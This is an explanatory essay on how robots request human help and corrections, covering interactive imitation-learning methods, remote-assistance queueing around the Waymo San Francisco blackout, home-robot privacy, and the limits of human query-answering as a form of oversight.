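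The robot starts with a small set of demonstrations and trains five versions of its policy on different samples of them. If the five disagree about what to do in a state, the state is probably unfamiliar. Another network estimates the robot's chance of finishing the task from that state, and the risk score is 1 minus this estimate. The risk score catches states that are familiar but difficult, such as when the robot has to put a ring over a peg.

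The person then chooses a rate, say 1% of time steps. If the robot has visited 10,000 states so far, the software sorts their unfamiliarity scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at the 9,900th, so that about 1% of states lie above it. It does the same with the risk scores. The robot calls for help when either score exceeds its threshold.

Because either score can trigger a call, a person who sets the rate at 1% may get calls at nearly 2% of steps. In the ring task, unfamiliar states triggered calls at 1.15% of steps and risky ones at 0.79%. The thresholds are also relative, so they don't directly reflect how much help the robot needs. Even a robot that rarely fails has a riskiest 1% of states. Brown and Goldberg suggest lowering the rate once the robot is in use, or at night when fewer operators are available.

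The robot takes control back under a stricter rule. Its proposed action has to be close to what the person is doing, and its risk has to be below the median risk of the states it has visited. This makes each intervention longer but stops control from switching back and forth. After each attempt, the robot retrains on everything the person did and recalculates its thresholds.

The experiments compare corrections with demonstrations fairly directly. In the simulated ring task, a policy trained on 4,004 steps of full demonstrations succeeded in 24 of 100 attempts without help. Another policy succeeded in 57 after training on 4,392 steps that included corrections, which the person chose when to make. ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 73, but it used 6,840 human-controlled steps, so some of its lead may come from more data. When a surgical robot had to thread a cable around four pegs, copying demonstrations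 failed in all 15 attempts, while ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12.

In a user study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while playing a memory card game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks, versus 5.1 with the next-best method, and people found 33 pairs of cards, versus 21. The study measured how well people and robots worked together, not how much the robots learned from the participants.

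### AutoIntervene: handing control over and back

A policy that plans several movements at a time can keep moving the robot smoothly even when the movements no longer suit the task. *AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) checks each proposed sequence of movements against a memory of successful attempts. A proposal has support if the robot or a person previously made similar movements in similar camera views. When two proposals in a row have too little support, the system hands control to an operator. The robot keeps making proposals in the background and takes over again once two in a row have enough support.

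The thresholds come from six expert demonstrations kept out of training. The robot gives up control when a proposal scores as badly as the worst 5% of those demonstrations on either visual similarity or movement. To regain control, its proposals must stay out of the worst 30% on both.

Tang and Zhi tested this with a real two-armed robot on seven tasks, such as folding a towel and packing a box with a lid. Each policy began with 30 demonstrations. The table shows average success in 25 unaided attempts per task, and the extra time a person spent controlling the robot.

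| Training data | Success | Extra control time per task |
|---|---|---|
| 30 demonstrations | 30.9% | none |
| 10 more full demonstrations | 56.0% | 466 s |
| Corrections, operator decides when to switch | 68.6% | 180 s |
| Corrections, AutoIntervene decides | 80.0% | 123 s |

Both kinds of correction worked better than extra demonstrations and needed much less human control, which agrees with what Ross and colleagues found in the kart game. AutoIntervene did better than the operator's own judgement on five tasks, but slightly worse at folding a towel and at passing a wooden potato from hand to hand. The control times don't include the time an operator spends waiting to be called.

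In a separate test, the researchers moved the box by 5 centimetres in ten attempts and left it in place in ten others. AutoIntervene called the operator every time the box had moved and never when it hadn't. But with only ten attempts in which the box stayed put, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 26%.

### Corrections as a guide to practice

DAgger and AutoIntervene train the robot to imitate the person's corrections. A robot can also practise the task by reinforcement learning, which rewards success, and use the corrections to guide its practice. *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for the last few millimetres of difficult tasks, such as plugging in a phone charger.

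BEE keeps a fine-tuned π0.5 frozen and trains a small network to adjust its movements. A second network, the correction model, learns how a person would change each proposed movement and how much those changes vary for each joint of the arm. BEE then limits how far the robot may stray from the predicted correction:

ρ = average over dimensions i of (a_i − â_i)² / σ_i²

In this formula, a_i is the robot's movement in dimension i, â_i is the predicted human correction, and σ_i is how much people's corrections vary. In the charging task, corrections varied about three times as much on the most variable joint as on the most consistent one, so the same deviation counts about nine times as much on the consistent joint. The robot has more freedom to explore where corrections vary more.

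The table compares BEE's success with that of the starting policy and RLT, which also practises with human corrections but doesn't weight them by consistency.

| Task | Starting policy | RLT | BEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug in a phone charger | 90.0% | 58.3% | 100.0% |
| Hang a snack packet on a rack | 0.0% | 21.7% | 85.0% |
| Align a cloth with a frame | 36.7% | 73.3% | 90.0% |
| Place a bowl (simulated) | 28.3% | 76.7% | 90.0% |

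Each method had 90 attempts at each real task and 45 at the simulated one. With about three times as much practice, RLT reached 96.7% on the charger, so BEE's advantage on that task is mostly that it learns faster. The figures for the charger and the cloth cover only the final, delicate phase of the task.

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, combine practice and corrections on a larger scale at the company Physical Intelligence. Their robots attempt a task, people label each attempt as a success or a failure, and expert operators sometimes take over to correct mistakes. A value function V then learns to predict how close the robot is to finishing. For each action, the software calculates an advantage:

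A = rewards over the next N steps + V(afterwards) − V(before)

An action has a high advantage if it leaves the robot better off than expected. The policy trains on both good and bad actions, each labeled good or bad, and the developers then run it with the label set to "good". The robot can therefore learn from a fumbled grasp, which a method that only imitates would have to discard.

Physical Intelligence reports that combining practice with corrections more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours. Because these results reflect both practice and corrections, they don't show how much the corrections contributed.

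### When the robot learns a wrong answer

The main objection to learning from answers is that some are wrong, and training makes the mistakes permanent. If a company trains one policy on answers from all its customers, a mistake from one home can spread to robots in others. Suppose 1,000 owners each answer one question a week, and 5% of them name the wrong cause, as Pathak and Krishna's scripted helper did. Fifty wrong answers would then enter the training data every week. An answer such as "glass ones are cups, not mugs" can also be right in one home and wrong in another.

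There is evidence that corrections can make a policy worse even when a robotics company collects them. When Zhao and colleagues used DAgger to train π0.5 on an operator's corrections for the phone charger, success fell from 90.0% to 63.3%. DAgger's guarantee depends on how closely a policy can match the expert, and no policy can closely match an expert who corrects the same movement differently each time. The starting policy was also already good, so its success rate had more room to fall than to rise. Zhao and colleagues ran this comparison on only one task.

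One way to address this is BEE's weighting by consistency, which did much better with the same kind of corrections. It helps with random variation but not with a mistake that someone makes every time. If an operator always squeezes too hard, the correction model will treat that grip as perfectly reliable and hold the robot close to it. Weighting could also treat differences between people as noise. If half of the owners want the glass mug and half want the ceramic one, their combined corrections are inconsistent, although each owner is consistent. Zhao and colleagues leave corrections from several operators to future work.

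OopsieRecover's checks have a similar limit. They test whether a rule fits what the person did, so a rule based on a mistaken correction can still pass. If the model runs out of revisions, the software also keeps the last version of the rule, even though it failed the checks. In a home, it would be safer to discard that rule or ask the person about it.

Developers can also test a new policy before releasing it. AutoIntervene trains only on interventions from attempts that ended in success, which removes some bad corrections, and measures unaided success after each round. A drop from 90% to 63% is easy to see in 60 attempts, but by a standard calculation, developers would need roughly 540 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 90% to 85%. Even then, a problem that affects only thin glass could go unnoticed, so the tests should include the objects that the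 corrections were about. They should also include tasks that already worked, since the microwave correction broke those.

Tests of this kind can't catch a wrong preference, because only the user can recognise one. It is better for the robot to store a preference such as "my mug is the glass one" for one person in one household and leave the shared policy unchanged. OopsieRecover's rules would suit this because they are stored outside the policy, where someone can read, change or delete them, although Bahety and colleagues didn't test this use. Removing one bad correction from a trained policy is harder and may require retraining from an older version.

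If every answer stayed in the home where the robot got it, each owner would have to explain the same problem. A company could keep answers about people's preferences local and share answers about how objects behave once an engineer has checked them. Keeping an unsafe answer local stops it from spreading, but it could still cause harm in that home.

### Who gave the corrections

Most of the corrections in these experiments came from researchers or operators.

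| System | Who corrected the robot |
|---|---|
| One-sentence corrections | The researchers |
| DAgger | A human expert for the kart, a planning program for Mario |
| ThriftyDAgger | An expert supervisor, plus ten people in the user study |
| AutoIntervene | Operators, background not described |
| OopsieRecover | People whose background isn't described |
| BEE | An operator, background not described |
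| π∗0.6 | Expert operators |

None of these experiments shows a robot improving through corrections from people known to be lay users. The ThriftyDAgger study comes closest, but its main text gives the participants' ages and not their experience with robots.

Equipment is one obstacle to testing these methods on owners. Tang and Zhi's operators held a second pair of robot arms that moved along with the first, and BEE's operators used a virtual-reality controller. One-sentence corrections would be the easiest to try in homes because they need no equipment. But the researchers who wrote the corrections knew that the software needed a direction, a size and a time. An owner who has just watched a mug fall is more likely to write "be careful with it", which specifies none of these.

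## Finding someone to answer

A robot can't use any kind of correction if nobody responds. If its owner is at work when it drops a mug, the robot has to wait or find someone else. It can ask people nearby, contact its owner by phone, or reach a remote centre whose staff answer questions from many robots.

| | People nearby | Owner | Remote centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Depends on the place and the time of day | Good in the evening, often poor during working hours | Day and night, unless many robots ask at once |
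| Delay | Seconds if someone is passing, otherwise a search | Seconds to hours | Usually seconds, but much longer in a surge |
| Cost | Other people's time, usually unpaid | The owner's attention | Wages, training and equipment |
| Privacy | They see what is already in front of them | Images can stay within the household | Strangers see what the cameras show |

### People who happen to be nearby

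Carnegie Mellon University's CoBots, wheeled robots built by Manuela Veloso's group, relied on help from office workers as they ran errands and escorted visitors around a multi-storey building. They had no arms, so a CoBot had to ask someone to press the lift button when it needed to change floors.

In *Is Someone in this Office Available to Help Me?* (2012), Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey studied whether people in the building would help a robot. Several were willing, but their work limited when they could help, and whoever was free wasn't always near the robot. The researchers therefore made the robot's route planner account for how likely the robot was to find an available person along each route.

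A longer route can save time if it passes more likely helpers. Suppose a robot can take a 60-second route past two offices, each with a 20% chance of containing someone who is free, or a 100-second route past five offices with a 40% chance each. If it finds nobody, it waits five minutes at the lift. (These numbers are invented.) The chance of finding nobody is 0.8² = 64% on the short route and 0.6⁵ = 8% on the long one. The average times are then:

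- short route: 60 + 0.64 × 300 = 252 seconds
- long route: 100 + 0.08 × 300 = 124 seconds

A planner like this will keep sending the robot to the most helpful people, who may get tired of being asked. The office workers also benefited from the CoBots' services, which gave them a reason to help. A stranger on the street has no such reason, and a home robot may have nobody nearby to ask.

### The owner

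Some questions, such as which mug the owner wants, have to wait until the owner is free. Waiting is often harmless. If the robot has put the mug safely on the counter, it can do another job and ask in the evening, perhaps with other questions it has saved.

A question about a hot pan can't wait that long. Each question therefore needs a deadline, after which the robot contacts someone else or leaves things in a safe state. Asking the owner first can also reduce the remote centre's work. If owners answered 60% of questions before the deadline, the centre would receive the other 40%, and the same staff could serve two and a half times as many robots.

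Asking owners is especially useful when many robots have the same problem at once. If a faulty update made 10,000 home robots drop glass mugs, a remote centre could receive 10,000 questions within minutes, while each owner would have to deal with only one robot.

### What remote staff do

The most detailed public information about remote centres comes from the driverless vehicle industry. In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff help vehicles on the road. Aurora, a trucking company, replied that its specialists can give a truck information or advice but can't steer it (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). If nobody responds, the truck should make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

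The robotaxi company Waymo works similarly. Its staff don't watch the cars continuously. A car sends a request when a situation is ambiguous, the next available agent replies, and the car decides whether to follow the advice. Waymo told Markey in a letter that agents answer requests in "a matter of seconds" on average. The company also said that cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers.

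Tesla goes further and lets its staff drive a robotaxi remotely as a last resort, starting from a standstill and going no faster than 10 miles per hour.

Most of the delay in getting an answer comes from waiting for a person, not from sending the data. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way transmission time of 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those abroad. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, treats this difference as a safety risk and cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. That is a good reason to limit direct control over a slow connection, but the difference matters much less when a stopped car is waiting for someone to look at a picture and answer a question, which takes seconds anyway.

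Remote help can be cheap if each request is short. Waymo reported about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time and more than 400,000 rides a week. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, or about 1.8 minutes per ride. At a hypothetical $20 an hour, that would cost about 59 cents per ride. The main difficulty is that requests don't arrive evenly, which the average doesn't show.

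### How a queue forms

The Straits Times' *Waymo admits its robotaxis call Filipino 'response agents' for help* (2026) put Waymo's fleet at about 2,500 vehicles in early 2026. Suppose these vehicles share 70 staff, each vehicle asks one question every 20 minutes, and each answer takes 30 seconds. The question rate and answer time are invented, because all seven companies refused to tell the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey how often their staff help.

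- The staff can give 70 × 2 = 140 answers a minute.
- The vehicles ask 2,500 / 20 = 125 questions a minute.

The staff can keep up, with capacity for 15 more questions a minute. How long a vehicle waits depends on how many people share the work as well as on the number of vehicles per person. If questions arrive at random and answer times vary randomly around 30 seconds, standard queueing theory gives

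average wait = C / (sμ − λ)

Here s is the number of staff, μ is how many questions each can answer per minute, and λ is how many questions arrive per minute. C is the chance that everyone is busy when a question arrives, which the standard Erlang C formula gives. The table compares teams of different sizes with about 36 vehicles per person.

| Vehicles | Staff | Questions that have to wait | Average wait before someone starts to answer |
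|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 70 | 26% | 1 second |
| 250 | 7 | 70% | 28 seconds |
| 36 | 1 | 90% | 4.5 minutes |

A large team does better because someone is usually finishing a call when the next one arrives, so a small company can't match it by copying its ratio of staff to robots. Specialisation reduces the benefit of a large team. Waymo sends each request only to agents certified for that type, so far fewer than 70 people may be able to answer a difficult one.

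Now suppose the vehicles start asking twice as often. They send 250 questions a minute, the staff still answer 140, and the backlog grows by 110 a minute. After ten minutes, 1,100 questions are waiting, and a new one will wait about eight minutes. Even if the question rate then returns to normal, the staff can reduce the backlog by only 15 questions a minute, so clearing it takes 73 minutes.

This somewhat overstates the surge, because a car waiting for an answer may not ask anything new, and some cars will resolve their questions without help. But the formula for ordinary days is too optimistic, because it assumes that the cars' questions are unrelated. A power cut can make hundreds of cars ask the same question at once.

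A robot therefore waits longer for an answer when the queue is longer, so one that could predict its wait could ask less often during a surge in requests. It should still wait for an answer if a mistake could cause irreversible harm, provided it has somewhere safe to wait.

### The San Francisco blackout

A surge like this stopped Waymo's cars on 20 December 2025. A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, about 130,000 homes and businesses according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark across a large part of the city.

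Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm before they cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals during a power outage one Saturday. It also says that the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests, which created a backlog and delayed some answers.

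According to The Voice of San Francisco, the cars handled the dark intersections with little difficulty at first, but by evening their requests were overloading the system. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told a city hearing in March 2026 that slow responses had left some cars stopped at intersections. Waymo eventually suspended its service and sent the cars back to their depots in waves.

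KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled for two minutes or longer. This is probably the number of stops rather than cars, because Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) put Waymo's San Francisco fleet at only about 1,000 cars. Most of the stalled cars got moving again without a tow. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 and first responders moved two.

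Even a short stop can do serious harm in the wrong place. SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority, reported that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

City dispatchers trying to get the cars moved also had to wait. They called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. A state law that took effect in July 2026 requires a human to answer such calls within 30 seconds.

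The city's emergency management director complained that first responders were becoming "default roadside assistance" for Waymo's cars. Like the office workers who pressed lift buttons for the CoBots, they were nearby and able to help, but they had emergencies to deal with and had never agreed to look after the cars.

### Too many questions or no connection?

CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* gave a different explanation, reporting that the cars lost contact with their base when the 5G mobile network failed. Most then pulled over and parked, while 63 stopped in intersections and waited for instructions. Axios also reported that the power cut had knocked out mobile networks.

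Waymo's statements about the delays differ slightly. City AM's *Waymo's Black Mirror moment raises questions for London launch* quotes the company as blaming the scale of the outage and "its impact on local connectivity". Waymo's longer account of the outage mentions only the spike in requests, and at the hearing its representatives again said that there had been too many requests.

The gradual build-up fits Waymo's explanation, but the two causes could have made each other worse. In the worked example, if poor connections lengthened each answer from 30 seconds to a minute, the staff could give only 70 answers a minute. Even the usual 125 questions a minute would then cause a backlog.

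The remedy depends on the cause. Extra staff can shorten a queue but can't help a car that has no signal. That car has to get out of the way on its own. Waymo told Markey that its cars can do this. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection, but that regulators had required them to have one. Outsiders can't tell how many cars stopped for each reason until someone publishes records of each car's connection and requests.

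### What Waymo changed

Waymo first responded by having its cars ask less often. The company said it had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and was now adjusting them for its larger fleet. It began sending cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively".

This should prevent some backlogs, but it also removes a safety check. The value of the check depends on how often a person told a car not to go. Markey asked what share of requests led to human input that altered the car's plan, and Waymo declined to say.

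At the hearing, Waymo also described more training for hotline staff, a system for handling the most important problems first, and better staffing during major incidents. It wouldn't say how many people it had added or how long its cars had blocked traffic. City supervisor Bilal Mahmood questioned the company's reliance on staff in the Philippines, but Jain said their location had made no difference. Jain was probably right if the problem was a queue, because a distant agent can answer about as many questions as a local one.

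On 17 February 2026, Waymo reported about 70 agents on duty and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. At the worked example's invented rates, 3,000 vehicles would ask 150 questions a minute, and the queue would grow even on an ordinary day. Waymo's cars must therefore need less staff time than the example assumes.

The fleet has grown quickly since then. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, put it at 4,488 vehicles at the end of November. If Waymo still had only 70 agents on duty, each would serve about 64 vehicles. Seventy agents could be enough on ordinary days, since Waymo says its cars ask for help less and less often per mile. But the staff it needs in a blackout depends on how many cars ask at once.

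A company can also take robots out of service before the queue gets too long. The robotaxi company Zoox said in its letter to Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are. If they are too busy, it can call in more people, transfer requests to another centre or make fewer robotaxis available. A company with home robots could likewise postpone optional chores when its staff are busy, leaving them free to help a robot that is blocking a doorway.

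### Which robot gets help first

When a centre can't help every robot at once, it needs a better rule than first come, first served. For example, a car blocking an ambulance should get help before 50 safely parked cars that asked earlier.

*Fleet-DAgger* (2022), by Ryan Hoque, Ken Goldberg and colleagues, describes a method for sharing a few supervisors among many robots. The software gives each robot a priority score and assigns the available supervisors to the robots with the highest scores. Robots with a score of zero carry on alone, even if a supervisor is free. After each round, the robots' shared policy trains on what the supervisors did, so helping one robot can benefit the others.

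The researchers' main scoring rule considers three things. It gives priority to robots that have already failed and need a person to reset them, then to those whose policy is uncertain, and then to those with a high risk of failing. With one supervisor and four home robots, the order might be:

| Robot | Situation | Place in the queue |
|---|---|---|
| A | Has fallen over and can't continue | 1 |
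| B | Is unsure how to grip an unfamiliar mug | 2 |
| C | Is doing a familiar task that often fails | 3 |
| D | Is wiping a table without difficulty | Gets no help |

Hoque and colleagues compared their method with four others on 100 simulated robots, and also tried it on four real robot arms with two people supervising remotely. With their method, robots earned up to 8.8 times as much reward per unit of human help as with the alternatives. In the simulations, however, programs stood in for the human supervisors. Real supervisors need time to understand each new scene, so switching them between robots would take longer.

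Helping failed robots first isn't always right either. A robot lying on the floor may be able to wait another minute, while another robot may be about to drop a glass mug near a child. A commercial centre would need to consider how much harm each minute of waiting could do.

Scoring each robot separately also ignores whether one robot is blocking others. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, pointed out that some robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout were blocking other robotaxis. Staff might have needed to move particular cars first to free the rest. A better score would count all the people and vehicles a stuck robot is holding up, including those that don't belong to the company.

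### When remote staff take over a home robot

A robotaxi usually needs only brief advice, but a home robot may need someone to do the whole job. When the robotics company 1X opened orders for its humanoid home robot NEO in October 2025, it planned to have its own staff take over chores the robot hadn't learned, using the robot's cameras to see and controlling its body remotely.

The owner, not the robot, would start this process by booking a session in an app. Booking spreads the work over the day, which makes surges less likely. But it doesn't help a robot that gets stuck halfway through a task when nobody has booked a session.

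Taking over also needs far more staff than giving advice. If a chore takes 20 minutes, one person working an eight-hour shift without breaks can do at most 24. A company whose customers each wanted one chore a day would need at least one shift for every 24 homes. If most customers wanted their dishes done after dinner, many of those shifts would have to overlap.

Before launch, 1X said that its staff could not connect without the owner's approval, that owners could put parts of the home off limits, and that software could blur people in the picture. Bernt Børnich, its chief executive, told *The Wall Street Journal* that the company needed data from customers' homes to improve the robot. An owner who agrees to a session may therefore also be agreeing to let the company train on what the robot records. Asking for the two permissions separately would be better, because an owner may want help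 with the dishes but not want the recordings used for training.

The owner's approval also doesn't cover everyone in the house. A guest or a cleaner may not know that someone is watching through the robot's cameras. A light or a spoken announcement would at least let them know, and the robot could ask people to agree or leave the room before the session starts.

### What remote staff can see

Robotaxi companies can limit what their staff see because most questions are about the road. Motional told Markey in a letter that its agents can access the exterior cameras and sensors but not the interior cameras or cabin audio. Zoox said its staff can't see riders' personal information. Waymo's staff sometimes check whether a car is occupied or clean, which presumably means looking inside.

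A home robot can't easily show a helper why it failed without also showing private information. The picture that shows why it dropped a mug may also show a bank statement, a medicine bottle or a child. Blurring people would hide the child, but not the bank statement or the medicine bottle.

The robot can reduce the problem by sending less. To ask whether a mug is glass or plastic, it could send one still image showing only the mug. But someone who sees only the mug can't warn the robot about a toddler beside the table. A question about safety may therefore need a wider view than a question about the object, and a person who takes over control needs live video of wherever the arm will move.

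Companies also have to decide what to do with the images afterwards. May Mobility told Markey in a letter that it doesn't keep the raw data streamed to its remote staff after a session ends. But it also said that it records the staff's screens for training and to improve its operations, and those recordings may show much of the same scene. A home robot company that promised to delete the camera feed would have to delete such recordings too.

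Where the staff work can also matter. Senator Edward J. Markey's office warned that remote centres abroad may be subject to foreign laws instead of US data-protection rules. A centre in the owner's country avoids that problem, but its staff are still strangers looking into someone's home. Some owners will accept this to get the kitchen cleaned, while others would rather come home to the broken mug on the floor, so a robot should let them choose in advance.

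## Whether answering a robot's questions amounts to oversight

Oversight here means the ability to learn of a problem, judge it and change what the robot does. Answering a robot's questions may fall short of this, because the person may never hear about the cases the robot doesn't raise. The robot can still look as if it is under human control, since a person settles every case it does raise.

The argument that answering queries provides oversight has four premises:

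- The robot notices the failures that matter.
- It reports them to a person.
- The person can judge the problem from what the robot shows them.
- The answer takes effect in time.

If a robot notices and reports its harmful failures, and people answer correctly and in time, nobody has to watch it. That would be an advantage, since people are bad at watching machines that rarely fail. But a failure gets corrected only if every step works. Suppose, for illustration, that a robot notices 80% of its harmful failures and reports 90% of those, people judge 80% of the reports correctly, and 90% of their answers arrive in time. Then people correct only 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 52% of the harmful failures, even though each step is fairly reliable.

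### When the robot doesn't notice

Suppose the robot's elbow knocks a wine glass off the counter while its gripper lifts the mug. The robot keeps a firm grip and delivers the mug, so it records a success and reports no failure. Current detectors miss many failures even of the task itself when the task is new.

A driverless car made a much worse mistake of this kind in October 2023. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes how a hit-and-run driver in another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi stopped, then dragged her 20 feet while pulling over, which is normally the safe response, because its software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. A car won't ask whether it is safe to move if it doesn't detect the person underneath it.

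People can still learn of the problem without the robot asking a question, because the owner of the wine glass will find the pieces.

### When the robot is sure and wrong

A robot that reports only what it is unsure about won't mention mistakes it makes confidently, such as bringing the wrong mug. The developer usually sets the confidence threshold, and so decides which cases the overseer sees. Changing it can be reasonable, as when Waymo cut back its cars' confirmation requests after the San Francisco blackout. But a company that wants fewer interruptions can also reduce oversight without telling anyone, and the person answering would notice only that there were fewer questions.

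Relying on a machine to flag problems can also make people worse at finding the ones it misses. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students do a simulated flying task that included watching a set of gauges. Some had a computer aid that signalled when a gauge needed attention. The gauges were always correct and in view, but the aid sometimes missed an event. Students with the aid responded to 59% of those events, while students without one responded to 97%.

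An owner who expects the robot to speak up may stop checking on it while it works in the kitchen, and could then catch fewer of the failures it doesn't report than the owner of a robot that never asks anything. This is a serious objection to treating the robot's questions as oversight. The effect depends on how much the owner would otherwise have watched the robot, and someone who was never going to watch it loses nothing when it starts asking questions.

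### When the person simply agrees

People tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when they could see that it is wrong, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious a series of breast X-rays looked. Each X-ray came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system, and some of the suggestions were wrong.

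| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. They were professionals doing their main job with the evidence in front of them, whereas an owner who gets the message "The mug was wet, so I'll dry it and try again. OK?" while cooking has less reason to check. But owners may be harder to mislead about their own preferences, because they know things like which mug is theirs without having to interpret an image.

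Showing the robot's confidence might not solve the problem. Jiang and colleagues describe earlier research in which robots predicted how well they would do a task, and novices ignored the predictions.

A company can look for careless approval by measuring how often people's answers change the robot's plan. Waymo declined to give Senator Markey this figure. A rate near zero could mean that the robot's plans are all good or that people are approving them without looking. To find out which, the company could occasionally ask about an old recording and suggest an answer it knows is wrong. If most people approve that answer too, their other approvals are weak evidence that they checked the plans. These tests would do no harm because the robot wouldn't act on the answers.

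### When there are only seconds left

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the classic account of why people struggle to rescue automated systems. Bainbridge wrote about control rooms in industrial plants. She argued that designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, but then leave people the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. The operator must watch for rare faults and take over when one occurs.

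Bainbridge thought people were badly placed to do either. Even a motivated person can't pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. She based this on wartime research by Norman Mackworth, whose volunteers watched a pointer move around a dial for two hours and reported occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that.

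Taking over from an automated system is hard because manual skills fade without practice, and because an operator who hasn't been controlling the process doesn't know what state it is in. Bainbridge noted that some plant operators arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

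A robot that calls for help saves people from having to watch it, but the person it calls still lacks practice at the task and doesn't know what led up to the call.

Experiments with automated cars show how long people take to get back into a task. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a motorway simulator to resume control when there was no emergency. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds, and reading beforehand made them slower. People can react faster in an emergency, but in *Take Over!* (Gold and colleagues, 2013), drivers given five seconds' warning of an obstacle drove worse than those given seven, although they reacted sooner.

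Real systems sometimes give people very little warning. In 2021, a test car from the company Pony.ai hit a road divider and a street sign within 2.5 seconds after its driving software shut down, according to the California State Assembly. Rounding errors had triggered the shutdown. In 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. US crash investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Its alert sounded 0.2 seconds before it hit her. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road, had been looking at her phone.

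Many robots can avoid this problem by stopping before they ask, but stopping isn't always safe. A robot holding a pan over a flame, for example, has to be able to make the pan safe without an answer. Remote operators would also benefit from a short replay of what led up to the question and from regular practice on simulated failures.

### Oversight that doesn't wait for a question

Defenders of queries can accept these objections and reply that queries were always meant to be used with other forms of oversight, such as having a stop control, checking some of the robot's reported successes and having specialists review its logs.

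A stop control lets a person act on a problem the robot hasn't detected or reported. Lay users seem willing to use one. Jiang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which novices gave stop commands more often than experts did. But a stop control works only if someone is watching and chooses to use it, and some customers of the serving robot with a button noticed a mistake without pressing it. The control also has to leave the robot in a safe state, which it won't do if cutting the power opens the gripper and the robot drops and breaks the mug it is holding.

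California lets emergency officials clear whole fleets of driverless vehicles from an area without any vehicle asking a question first. The officials can declare the area off limits, and companies must direct their vehicles to leave it within two minutes, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

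Random checks address silent failures more directly. Suppose a robot fails in 10 of every 100 tasks and notices 8 of the failures. If it has no false alarms, it reports 92 successes, and 2 of those (about 2%) are really failures. If q is the share of reported successes that are really failures, the chance that k random checks include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − q)^k

If q is 2%, it takes 149 checks to have a 95% chance of including at least one mistake. An owner who watched one recording a day would need about five months. A company could check that many of its customers' recordings in a day if they agreed to share them, but it might miss a problem that affects only one kitchen. Owners would still have to check for mistakes that only they can recognise, such as the wrong mug.

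Reviewers will miss some failures even when they look, because failures are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If reviewers missed 30% of the robot's silent failures, the 149 checks would become 213. A company could add recordings of known failures to the ones its reviewers see, to measure how many they miss and to make failures less rare.

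Specialists who review logs see a failure, such as a broken wine glass, too late to prevent it, but they can change what every robot does next. They therefore oversee the policy more than the individual attempt.

What the specialists learn depends on what triggers a log entry. California now requires companies testing vehicles to report hard braking, even if the car's software detected no problem. Braking counts as hard if the car loses at least 3 metres per second of speed while decelerating at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. A home robot could similarly log every unexpected force on its arm, including the bump that knocked over the wine glass.

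Other definitions leave gaps. California also requires reports of "immobilizations", but only when a car stops in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it away. A car that blocks a lane for eight minutes until a remote assistant's advice gets it moving doesn't count as one. Of the more than 1,500 long stops during the San Francisco blackout, only the 64 in which someone had to move the car would clearly qualify.

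California has also stopped collecting reports of every "disengagement", which had included cases where a test driver took over as a precaution. Companies now report only takeovers in response to a system failure. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* argues that the old reports gave no meaningful insight into safety. The change removes many uninformative reports, but a precautionary takeover can be the only sign that a person saw a danger the car had not detected.

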